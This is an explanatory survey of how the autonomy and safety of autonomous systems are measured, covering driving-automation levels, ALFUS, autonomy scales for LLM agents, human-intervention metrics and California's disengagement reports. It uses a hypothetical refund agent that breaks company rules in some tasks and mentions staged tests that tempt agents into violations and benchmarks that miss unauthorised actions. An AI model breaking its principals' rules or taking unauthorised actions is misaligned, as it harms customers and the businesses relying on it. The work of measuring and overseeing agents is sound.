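# Measures for evaluating autonomous agent systems, and why there is no agreed measure of safe autonomy

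## What a measure of safe autonomy has to measure

An autonomous agent system is a machine or program that perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and acts towards a goal without a person directing each step. A semi-autonomous system does this for some functions or some of the time, and relies on a person for the rest. Engineers who build these systems, companies that buy them and officials who regulate them want to know when it is safe to leave one unsupervised. They have no agreed way to measure this, and much of the disagreement is about what to count.

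In the familiar case of a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and watches the road within an operating context, meaning the tasks, environment and conditions its makers had in mind, such as certain streets or weather. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's vocabulary for these cars, avoids the word "autonomous". It explains that people have stretched the word from independent decision-making to any automated function, and that the word now obscures whether a car depends on outside systems to work. One car can also combine a cruise control that needs an attentive driver with a parking feature that needs none.

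Rescue robots are often less autonomous than the word "robot" suggests. After a fire at a German chemical plant in November 2024, a tracked robot opened a valve beside a damaged reactor containing explosive gas, while everyone stayed about 200 metres away. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators drove it by remote control throughout. The team had a module of extra sensors and assistance software for the robot, but removed it because they could not set up the Wi-Fi link it needed over that distance. Without waypoint navigation, which lets an operator mark a spot and have the robot drive there by itself, the short approach to the valve took about ten minutes. The robot's autonomy that day depended as much on a radio link as on the robot itself. By contrast, the robot in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026)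 is semi-autonomous. It explores a simulated disaster site under its own software, and an operator intervenes by placing waypoints.

An LLM agent is a software agent in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses the actions, usually by calling tools such as browsers or databases. A shop might put one in charge of refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's policy, and then issues or refuses the refund.

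### Metrics, benchmarks, thresholds and standards

A metric is a rule that turns observed behaviour into a number or a grade, such as the share of refund requests that an agent completes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For example, a benchmark might give three rival agents the same 500 invented refund requests. An acceptance threshold is the metric value at which somebody will agree to deploy the system. Choosing that value requires a judgement about consequences that the metric can't provide.

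The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a standard as a document that rests on consensus, has the approval of a recognised body, and gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. A standard may contain a metric and a threshold, or neither. The SAE International taxonomy, for example, imposes no requirements. The groundwork for language model standards is recent. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft guide until the end of March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

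Validity is the degree to which a metric captures the property its users want to measure. It is a concern for benchmarks because, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out, they measure abstract constructs indirectly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. If the word problems are a poor test of reasoning, a model can score well and still reason badly.

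*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out the kinds of evidence that bear on this, and they carry over easily to the refund agent:

- Content validity asks whether the test covers the whole property. A set of requests with no fraudsters in it would fall short.
- Criterion validity asks whether the score moves with some outside measure of the same thing, such as the losses an auditor finds later.
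- Convergent and discriminant evidence shows that the score agrees with related measures and does not track unrelated ones. If a safety score rises whenever the agent writes more politely, something has gone wrong.

Such evidence is patchy. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, citing "harmlessness" as one example. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That is stronger than the review can support, since about half the articles did offer some evidence, though it could be as little as a suggestion that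 the design captured users' intentions better.

### The dispute over what an agent is

A benchmark for agents also needs some agreement on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed how researchers evaluate agents and found no standard definition of the term. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. A fixed script that consults a language model at one step and then pays a refund would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but would fail Anthropic's.

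The argument over what counts as an agent is decades old. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, which *EEFA* (2026) repeats, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, which includes a thermostat. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, cites a 1995 warning by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings that "agent" might become a "noise term". Bent illustrates the damage with two papers from one AI conference. The "agents" in one are language models linked in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while those in the other learn by trial and error to play hide-and-seek.

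Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. It must change its environment in a lasting and observable way, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and maintain a model of its environment that persists between interactions. The thermostat does not meet these requirements. The refund agent moves money and plans, but if it starts each request with no memory of the previous one, whether it qualifies depends on whether an "interaction" means a whole request or a single step within it.

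Above that minimum, Bent treats agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions. Lassiter and Bent use the same five dimensions to classify existing evaluation methods.

| Dimension | What it covers | Some of what the survey places there |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Understanding the surroundings and having an effect on them | Navigation, tool use, consistency over repeated runs, resistance to attack |
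| Learning and adaptation | Improving performance and modifying behaviour | Cost, planning, reliability, predictability |
| Autonomy | Operating without outside guidance | Scales of autonomy, rule violations, severity of harm, human interventions |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Forming, understanding and achieving objectives | Share of tasks completed, recovery from errors |
| Temporal coherence | Keeping memory, context and intent consistent | Drift away from an initial state |

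The table maps the literature well, but it is less helpful for decisions about safety because safety has no row of its own. Lassiter and Bent put most of the safety metrics under autonomy, reasoning that harmful behaviour becomes more likely as agents gain autonomy. They put resistance to attackers under environmental interaction, though it matters just as much to a shop whose agent can pay out money.

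### Autonomy, performance and safety

Whether we can leave an agent unsupervised depends on three questions: how autonomous it is, how well it works, and how safe it is. An agent can rate high on one and low on another, so a measure of one may be useless for judging another.

Autonomy concerns how decisions and actions are divided between person and machine, and engineers usually grade it in levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that there is no standard way to classify or measure it for AI agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) that autonomy is a design decision and need not follow capability, meaning what the system can do when someone tries it. A developer can keep the same model and change only how often the agent has to consult its user. Zheng, Dong and colleagues, writing from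 inside ExxonMobil, draw a similar distinction in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). They compare the agent to an employee who could do a task alone but must still ask for approval. For example, a refund agent may be able to pay any sum but have to ask a clerk about large ones.

Some definitions of autonomy include performance. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023) defines a robot's autonomy with respect to a purpose and a required level of performance. One argument for this is that a robot that cannot do its job will eventually need a person's help. But it also means that a robot can lose autonomy by getting worse at its work, even if people have no more control over it than before.

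How well a system works is often easy to judge for software, but in the field it depends on what people wanted. Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* describes three days in the summer of 2026 when a team steered camera-carrying robots into collapsed buildings. They found no survivors, so the mission would score zero on a count of survivors found, but establishing that nobody was trapped at a site helped the rescue crews.

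Good performance does not imply safety either. *LSM* (2024), a paper on a safety metric for the software that finds lane markings for self-driving cars, describes a detector that had a recall of about 0.90 in one simulated town (it found most of the lane that was there) and a precision above 0.70 (most of what it reported was real). Its safety score still averaged 0.59, which meant that a collision with minor injuries could occur, and fell to 0.00 on some frames. In other scenes precision was low but the car was safe, because the detector placed the lane accurately enough from side to side. Benchmarks for LLM agents can also miss unsafe behaviour. *EEFA* observes that the widely used AgentBench and SWE-bench score only whether the agent got the task right, and that WebArena, which sets tasks on realistic websites, does not measure whether the agent took unauthorised actions along the way.

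The usual starting point for defining safety is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for standards writers from the two main international standards bodies. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the probability depends partly on how much people or property are exposed to the hazard. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. A safe product therefore still carries some risk, and measurement cannot show that a system is safe until somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable. The guide also advises against using "safe" as a label, and recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

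The definition suits cars and robots better than software. ISO/IEC defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, which covers a crash. A refund agent that shows one customer another customer's address may have caused no such harm, but the shop would still want to know. Approaches to measurement differ on whether to count such violations, meaning actions that break a rule whether or not harm follows.

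Agreement on how to measure safety has been slow even where harm is plain, as in driving. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) traces research on vehicle safety metrics back to at least 1967, but found no metric or set of metrics that the whole community accepted. It also compared metrics on one common situation, a car following another, and found no dominant consensus. A system's level of autonomy cannot serve as the missing safety measure. SAE International warns that a driving feature may fail the definition of a given level because it sometimes needs a remote person to take over, and that calling the feature "unsafe" for that reason would be wrong.

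### A thousand refund requests

Suppose a shop tries out an LLM agent on 1,000 refund requests. The agent completes 920 of them. It breaks a company rule in 20 tasks, including 12 of the completed ones, so it completes 908 tasks within the rules. Two of the violations are high severity and 18 are low severity. A person intervenes (approves, corrects, stops or takes over from the agent) once in each of 150 tasks, including 130 of the 908 completed within the rules.

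The counts do not establish whether the agent is safe enough to run alone. They do not show how many violations the staff prevented by stepping in, or how a human clerk would have handled the same requests. They also do not determine how many high-severity violations the shop and its customers would tolerate.

People who work on the problem would answer in seven ways. Some would first grade the agent's level of autonomy, to establish who decides and who acts before they look at any results. Others would start with the 150 interventions and measure the agent's need for human help. Road-safety researchers would ask what harm the agent did in real use, and over how much exposure. Reliability researchers would repeat the same requests, first under the same conditions and then under changed ones, because an average can hide erratic behaviour. Designers of staged tests would tempt the agent to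 break rules and record whether it did. Capability evaluators would ask how much the agent could do unaided if nobody held it back. They often express this as a time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Advocates of the safety case would ask the shop for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent is acceptably safe for this particular job.

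## Rating systems by level of autonomy

The main argument for grading autonomy on an ordered scale is practical. An army that wants a robot truck has to tell the manufacturer how much the truck should do by itself, the manufacturer has to design to that requirement, and somebody has to test the result. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) reports that American military users had struggled for years to find a common way of stating such requirements. They wanted shared definitions, so that organisations could compare systems, and a way to say how much autonomy they expected. Senior officials needed a short description, while engineers and testers needed enough detail to check a machine against.

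Regulators also need to grade autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that rules which ignore levels of autonomy would treat an agent that follows a fixed workflow the same as one that acts independently. Such rules would either place needless barriers on the simple agent or leave the independent one without the oversight it needs.

### From ten levels of control to six levels of driving

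Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known early scale in 1978, while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the lowest of its ten levels, a person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer offers options, recommends one, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person stops it in time. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts without having to tell anyone.

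Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens extended the idea in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allowing a different level of automation at each. The refund agent would then have four grades instead of one. It might, for example, gather a customer's order history entirely by itself but play no part in deciding on large refunds.

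The driving scale of SAE International went back to a single grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise its six levels:

- At level 0 the driver does everything.
- At level 1 the car has a single function that assists the driver.
- At level 2 it combines several such functions, but the driver must stay engaged.
- At level 3 it handles all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over.
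- At level 4 it needs no driver under specific conditions.
- At level 5 it needs no driver under any conditions.

On this scale, levels 2 and 3 differ in what the person has to do, while levels 4 and 5 differ only in where and when the car can drive. A level 4 car that covers a whole country may therefore be far more useful than one that covers a few streets, but both get the same grade.

### ALFUS, a scale that includes the job and the surroundings

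NIST sponsored a more ambitious attempt through its working group on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), which held 17 workshops between 2003 and 2007 and aimed to cover machines in the air, on the ground, and on and under water. Huang and colleagues explain the group's approach with the example of a washing machine, which needs no human help during a cycle but which nobody would call highly autonomous. Independence from people means little unless we also know how difficult the task and surroundings are, so the group graded all three.

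**Human independence** covers the share of mission time during which operators interact with the machine, the share of the plan people write in advance, and the operator's workload. It also covers the kind of instruction the operator gives, from assigning a whole mission to controlling individual motors.

**Mission complexity** covers how many layers of subtasks a mission has, how much the machine must coordinate with others, how well it can replan, and how much it must understand about its situation.

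**Environmental complexity** is based on the ratio of all the moves a robot could make to the moves that would meet its objective. In the middle of a flat, empty field every move works, so the ratio is 1. It rises as more of the possible moves become mistakes, and is infinite if no move works. The ratio misses some kinds of difficulty. A railway and a tunnel through rubble may each allow only one move, the correct one, which gives both a ratio of 1. The group therefore added a separate grade for how tightly the robot fits in the space.

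To rate a machine, an evaluator goes through these steps:

1. Choose the metrics that apply, and give each a weight.
2. Break the mission into tasks and subtasks until the pieces are small enough to score.
3. Score each of the smallest subtasks on each metric.
4. Take a weighted average of the scores for each subtask, then average upwards through the larger tasks to the whole mission.
5. Report one score for each of the three axes.

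Huang and colleagues illustrate the averaging with a military scouting mission. One subtask, moving to a position at a safe distance, scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1 and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2. They divide the weighted total by the number of metrics, so the subtask scores (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8. A true weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. With their method, two perfect scores of 10 would produce an 11. The group had not decided whether weights should add up to a fixed total, and advised using only weights of zero and one in the meantime.

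Even correct averages can mislead. A robot that perceives its surroundings poorly cannot carry out sophisticated tactics, however good its tactical software is. Huang and colleagues accept that the lower of the two scores should then count, rather than the average.

The group considered combining the three axes into a single index but generally thought this would oversimplify. For example, three designs in the 2007 document score (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6) for mission, environment and independence. Each set adds up to 15, so a buyer who saw only the total could not tell the designs apart, even though the second does simple jobs with little help and the third does complicated jobs in easy surroundings.

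Because of this emphasis on context, the group renamed the whole three-part assessment from "level of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability" and kept "autonomy level" for the human independence axis alone. People at the workshops had often asked whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a robot when both act entirely by themselves. Under the new terms, the two can have the same autonomy level and still differ greatly in the missions and environments they can handle.

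By 2007 the group's definitions had begun to appear in standards from ASTM International, in the Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems, in a US Department of Defense safety guide, and in work on performance measures for rescue robots. According to NIST's record of Huang's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I* (2004), the volume of definitions, the group later formed the Performance Measures Subcommittee of SAE's committee on unmanned systems. But in 2007 many of the metrics still had no scale, and the group had no formulas for environmental factors such as soil and obstacles.

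### Four scales for AI agents

Scales for software agents are simpler because they leave out the agent's surroundings and describe only how the agent and a person share the work. Lassiter and Bent compare four of these scales.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the levels of driving automation to grade how much an agent can do without its principal, the person or group that directs it. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues (2023) grade systems by the role of the AI, from tool to independent agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade them by the role of the user. The OECD grades them by what has to happen before the system acts.

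The scales are easy to confuse because they share words. "Consultant" is the second level on Morris's scale, where a person consults the AI, but the third level on Feng's, where the AI consults a person.

Suppose the shop lets its refund agent pay small refunds by itself while a clerk watches and can stop it. For large refunds, the agent has to wait for the clerk's approval.

| Scale | Levels, from lowest to highest | Refund agent |
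|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | No, restricted, partial, intermediate, high and full autonomy (0 to 5) | Level 3, intermediate |
| Morris and colleagues | AI as tool, consultant, collaborator, expert, agent (1 to 5) | Level 4, expert |
| Feng and colleagues | User as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer (1 to 5) | Level 4, approver |
| OECD | System only recommends; acts if a person approves; acts unless a person stops it; acts without human involvement | Second level for large refunds, third for small ones |

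These grades are debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 fits because the agent does most tasks alone but needs a person for critical decisions. But their level 4 covers agents that do everything alone in certain circumstances, and the shop could argue that small refunds are such circumstances. The choice depends on whether a large refund is a critical decision within the job or a separate circumstance.

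The OECD scale gives the system two grades because it acts under different rules for large and small refunds. Having two grades is inconvenient for anyone who wants a single label, but it describes the arrangement more accurately than the other three scales do.

The scale by Feng and colleagues has a different problem. If the clerk can also take over a half-finished request, the agent has a feature of level 2, because at level 3 and above the user may have no way to take control directly. But they define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In a shop that is the customer, so read literally, the scale has no place for the clerk, who does all the supervising. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's term "principal" avoids this problem.

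The 150 human interventions in the shop's trial are not enough to determine the system's autonomy level either. ALFUS would use the share of time that people spend interacting with the system, and an approval may take a few seconds or half an hour. Its reference table assigns levels 4 to 6 to systems whose decisions a person approves, with interaction times of 36% to 65%, and levels 7 to 9 to systems with interaction times of 6% to 35%. If a clerk approved large refunds but spent only a tenth of the time doing so, the system would fit levels 4 to 6 by description but levels 7 to 9 by interaction time.

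### Autonomy as a design choice

Morris and colleagues expect agents to reach higher levels of autonomy as their capabilities grow. Feng and colleagues see the level as a design decision. They illustrate this with one imaginary agent that has the same model, tools and computer throughout and is given one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

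At level 1 the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At level 2 the user and agent divide the work and share a document. At level 3 the agent does the work but asks the user which topics to explore and which references to trust. At level 4 it asks only for things like passwords and approval of the format. At level 5 it produces the finished report, and the user can only read its activity logs or press an emergency off-switch.

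Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency but less autonomy.

The argument works better for reducing an agent's autonomy than for increasing it. A developer can always make a capable agent stop and ask. A developer can also remove the checks from a weak agent, but the agent may then fail with nobody watching. Feng and colleagues point out that a weak agent can still act alone on simple, well-defined tasks, but this means that capability still limits which levels of autonomy are sensible for a given job.

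The proposed test also has trouble separating an agent's autonomy from its capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the tester sets a success threshold and runs the agent without any help. If the agent reaches the threshold, it is at level 5. If not, the tester provides the help allowed at level 4, then level 3, and so on until the agent succeeds. But one agent might fail the first round because its developer made it wait for approval, and another because it can't do the task. The test would give both the same lower grade, though only the first has low autonomy by design.

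Feng and colleagues want an independent body to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it when any of these changed. The levels can be used without certification, and the AI Agent Index, a public survey of deployed agents, already applies them.

### A numerical score for fully autonomous machines

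Most scales do little to distinguish between machines that no longer need people. Two driverless cars can both be at the top level even if one drives much better. Nasser Gyagenda and Hubert Roth's *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* addresses this by combining a level, which shows whether a machine meets the requirements of its job, with a degree, which shows by how much.

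The evaluator lists the capabilities that the job requires and sets limits for each. Driving has seven in their example: control of position along and across the road, control of speed in the same two directions, control of heading, object detection, and local path planning. Each capability then gets two scores:

- reliability = permitted variance of the error ÷ actual variance
- responsiveness = permitted response time ÷ actual response time

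A score of at least 1 means the capability meets its limit, and the formulas set any lower score to 0. A machine that passes everywhere it has to work is at level 4, "unconditional full autonomy". Levels 3, 2 and 1 are for machines that pass in some places but fail in others because of their response times, reliability, or both. Any machine under outside control or supervision is at level 0.

For a job with *n* capabilities, the degree of autonomy is:

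degree = n² ÷ the sum of [1 ÷ (reliability × responsiveness)] over all capabilities

This is *n* times the harmonic mean of the products, a type of average that low values reduce sharply. The lowest possible passing score is *n*, which is 7 for driving.

Gyagenda and Roth apply the formulas to two invented vehicles in a world that has only motorways and built-up areas. Vehicle A can control its position along the road to within 1.00 metre, which meets the 1.40-metre limit for motorways but not the 0.29-metre limit for built-up areas. Vehicle B can control its position to within 0.15 metres and meets every other limit too. So A is at level 2 and B is at level 4.

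On motorways, however, A has a degree of 27.5 and B only 23.5, mainly because B's control of its sideways speed only just meets the motorway limit, which greatly lowers the harmonic mean. The degree therefore helps to find a machine's weak points, but a buyer who compared only motorway scores would pick A, which cannot drive in town.

A more serious flaw is that the reliability formula, taken literally, would give a detector that misses nearly everything the same score as one that misses almost nothing. For capabilities that either succeed or fail, such as detecting an object, Gyagenda and Roth use the variance of a success rate *p*, which is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) and is therefore the same at 2% as at 98%. An evaluator would have to check the success rate separately.

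The framework also provides no useful information about most of today's software agents. The refund agent is at level 0 because a clerk supervises it, regardless of how well it works.

### Objections and replies

The most influential criticism of levels of autonomy came from the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many military studies of these levels and recommended that the Department of Defense abandon the idea.

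One of the board's objections is that levels draw attention to the machine. If a development plan is a series of levels, engineers work on the computer functions needed for the next level and neglect how the computer and its operator will work together. It thought this had produced brittle designs, which cope badly with the unexpected and need extra staff to compensate.

It also objected that a system can be at several levels at once. A drone might hold its course by itself while a person studies the pictures it sends and decides what to do. A single level for the whole drone would not show this division of work, or that it can change when the drone lands or loses its radio link.

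In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Jeffrey Bradshaw and three colleagues argued that autonomy has at least two dimensions: self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A refund agent with a spending limit can be high on self-sufficiency and lower on self-directedness, so a single scale cannot rank such systems. Bradshaw and his colleagues also rejected levels of autonomy as a scientific basis for development plans.

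Newman (2020), an aviation writer, goes further in *Coming to Terms* and argues that autonomy has no levels, because a system does a given task either under supervision or autonomously. The refund agent isn't autonomous if the clerk is watching it and is willing to stop it, but it is if the clerk could stop it and doesn't watch. In Newman's view, developers create automation, which does have levels, and users grant autonomy when they trust the system enough to stop supervising it.

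Newman is right that a designer alone cannot set an agent's level of autonomy, which is a problem for Feng's account. But people also stop paying attention because they are bored or busy, and Feng and colleagues worry that such users will approve whatever the agent proposes. By Newman's test, a distracted clerk would make the agent autonomous without deciding to trust it.

Evaluators have also found existing scales hard to apply. Gyagenda and Roth cite a trial of ten frameworks, including ALFUS, on six unmanned aircraft. Only four could classify all six aircraft, and only one could do so unambiguously. Even that one did not distinguish among an aircraft that could work unsupervised, one that needed supervision, and one flown entirely by remote control.

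Defenders of levels can answer some of these criticisms well. The Defense Science Board itself explains that Sheridan intended his levels as a vocabulary for describing the interaction between person and machine at a given moment, and that others misread them as steps in a development plan. Used as he intended, they allow a system to have several grades at once. The four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues explicitly allow this too. Under ALFUS, evaluators can grade individual tasks and subsystems, and a machine's level may vary during a mission. SAE International grades driving features, not whole cars. Feng's scale is based entirely on what the user does, so the complaint that levels focus on the machine does not apply to it.

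Each of these refinements replaces a single grade with a profile, but levels were originally attractive because a buyer or an official could use them without reading a profile.

Under the board's own replacement for levels, designers consider who in the chain of command uses each function, how the division of work changes during a mission, and what they give up for each improvement, such as resilience for precision. These are good questions for a design team, but they don't produce a requirement that a buyer could write into a contract or a category that a regulator could attach rules to. The objections to levels are therefore much stronger when engineers use them to plan a design than when officials use them to sort finished products.

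### Levels and safety

None of these scales measures safety. The refund agent would have received the same grade on all four agent scales if it had broken no rules in the shop's trial, or ten times as many as it did.

Huang and colleagues in the ALFUS group postulate that risk rises with the gap between the capability a mission requires and the capability the machine has. They present no data for this, and note that some risk may remain even when the machine meets every requirement.

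Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as important for safety because each higher level means less frequent or weaker oversight. But they grade an agent's potential impact separately, which they call "efficacy". Efficacy combines how much the agent can change with the kind of environment it works in, which may be simulated, mediated or physical. In a mediated environment, the agent can affect the world only through people. An agent with limited powers in the physical world has the same efficacy grade as one with intermediate powers in a mediated environment. The refund agent is hard to place because it pays out real money without a human intermediary but does not touch physical objects.

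A lower level of autonomy may not mean less risk. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that needs a user's approval to do so. The risks are similar if the user simply clicks "approve", though the level 5 agent might count as more dangerous under a company's safety rules. They also accept that human involvement can make results worse when the information is too complex for the user to follow. Their proposed certificate would show only that an agent stays at or below a certain level, though a developer could use it as evidence in a wider argument that the agent is safe.

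Gyagenda and Roth come closest to measuring safety, because their limits on error are meant to reflect the risk that manufacturers and regulators will accept. To keep the calculation simple, however, they assume that every failure causes an accident and that every accident is of the worst kind, so risk depends only on how often the machine fails. In the shop, a refund one penny short would be rated as serious as sending a customer's address to a stranger.

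## Counting how much human help a system needs

A level of autonomy describes how people plan to share work with a machine. Some researchers prefer to measure how much of the work people end up doing. They count or time human interventions, and rate a system as more autonomous the less help it needs.

The approach has practical advantages. Help is easy to observe, because software can log whether a clerk approved a refund. The shop can also calculate what the help costs. If each of the 150 interventions in its trial took two minutes, it paid for five hours of clerks' time, which it can compare with the cost of having clerks handle all 1,000 requests. Evaluators can also compare very different machines, because a tenth of an operator's time is the same amount of attention whether it goes to a drone or a refund agent.

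### Neglect time and fan-out

The basic measures come from robotics. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich treat robots that need no human help as a marginal goal. They think people mostly want robots that make good use of limited human attention, so they begin with what happens when the operator stops paying attention to the robot.

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its effectiveness drops below a minimum that the evaluator sets. For example, a simple robot might travel in whatever compass direction the operator gives it until it meets a tree or a rock, then stop and wait. Its neglect time is the time until it stops. Denser obstacles shorten that time, so a neglect time holds only for a particular kind of terrain.

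Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then spends on the robot. It includes working out what has happened and deciding what to do, as well as giving the instruction. The other measures follow from these two:

- attention demand = IT ÷ (IT + NT)
- free time = 1 − attention demand
- fan-out = (IT + NT) ÷ IT

Fan-out estimates how many robots of the same kind one person can run at once. If a robot works for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, its attention demand is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. The operator is free 90% of the time, and the fan-out is 10. The table compares this robot with three invented alternatives.

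| Robot | NT (minutes) | IT (minutes) | Attention demand | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| Works twice as long alone | 18 | 1 | 5.3% | 19 |
| Takes half as long to instruct | 9 | 0.5 | 5.3% | 19 |
| Works three times as long alone, but is hard to instruct | 27 | 9 | 25% | 4 |

Doubling the neglect time has the same effect as halving the interaction time, because only their ratio matters. The last row illustrates Olsen and Goodrich's warning that a robot that takes its orders in formal logic might run unaided for a long time, but writing the orders could take so much effort that the operator ends up worse off.

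A fan-out of 10 is an upper limit. An operator with ten of the original robots would always be busy, and if two stopped at the same time, one would have to wait. Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of robots, since the operator has to choose which one to help and remember what it was doing. Sometimes the job sets a lower limit, because a third robot doesn't help if there are only two targets to reach.

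Interaction time (IT) is hard to measure with a stopwatch because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving the operator more robots than anyone could manage and regularly counting how many are working effectively. The average count is the fan-out, and IT = NT ÷ (fan-out − 1). If an operator kept only seven of the 9-minute robots busy, the true interaction time would be 1.5 minutes. Another method is to give the operator a second task. In one experiment they cite, people driving a robot did many more mental arithmetic problems when the robot handled more of the driving.

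A robot can score better on neglect time just by moving more slowly. At half the speed, it takes twice as long to reach the next tree, so it looks more autonomous. Evaluators therefore also need to measure how well the robot does its job.

In 2006, Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues from several universities and government laboratories proposed a shared set of measures in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*. The set includes the number of interventions per unit of time, the ratio of operator time to robot time, and fan-out. An operator who spends 5 minutes entering a plan that keeps a robot going for an hour has a ratio of 1:12. By the formulas above, that is an attention demand of 7.7% and a fan-out of 13.

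They also measure how long a robot in trouble waits for help. They divide this response time into the time it takes to deliver the robot's request, for the operator to notice it, to understand the situation and plan, and to act. A slow radio link would delay the request, while a badly designed screen might make the operator slower to notice it.

Comparisons need care even with shared metrics. Steinfeld and colleagues use "intervention" only for unplanned interactions, so a clerk's routine approval of a large refund would not count, though it is one of the shop's 150. They warn that communication delays, slow robot software, and the operator's training and stress can all distort results. They also note that military drones such as the Predator needed many people per aircraft. This is a fan-out below 1, which the formula can't produce because it assumes a single operator.

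### Disengagements on California's roads

The best-known count of human help comes from self-driving cars. Under regulations dating from 2014, California required companies to report each year how many miles their test cars drove autonomously and how often the cars "disengaged", meaning that the safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. Dividing the miles by the disengagements gives a simple score.

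For 2019, Claims Journal (2020) reported 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 12,221 for Cruise. The rate Lampinen gives for Lyft that year in *Beyond disengagements and miles* works out to about 26. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used the 2025 figures to argue against Uber's robotaxi plans. Its press release, *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go…*, gave 60,682 miles per disengagement for Zoox, 19,234 for Waymo and 646 for Nuro.

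The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had warned against this use. Its announcement of the 2025 data, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), says the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

Companies could count different things under different conditions, and this is a bigger problem than chance. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, but if they occurred at random and at a steady rate, its true figure would probably still be between about 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement, well above Waymo's.

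Even the state described the rule in two ways. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, limits the definition to detected failures and cases in which safety required the driver to take over. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the latest changes to the rules, describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that used the narrow definition would have scored better than a rival that had identical cars but reported every deactivation.

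Companies also tested on different roads. In *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress*, Urmson, then chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, notes that miles on quiet freeways are easy to accumulate but less instructive than miles in a difficult city. He argues that very few disengagements may mean a car isn't meeting enough situations to learn from, and that developers shouldn't try to minimise the number just because the public sees it. A company could lower its count by choosing easy roads, or by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would be dangerous.

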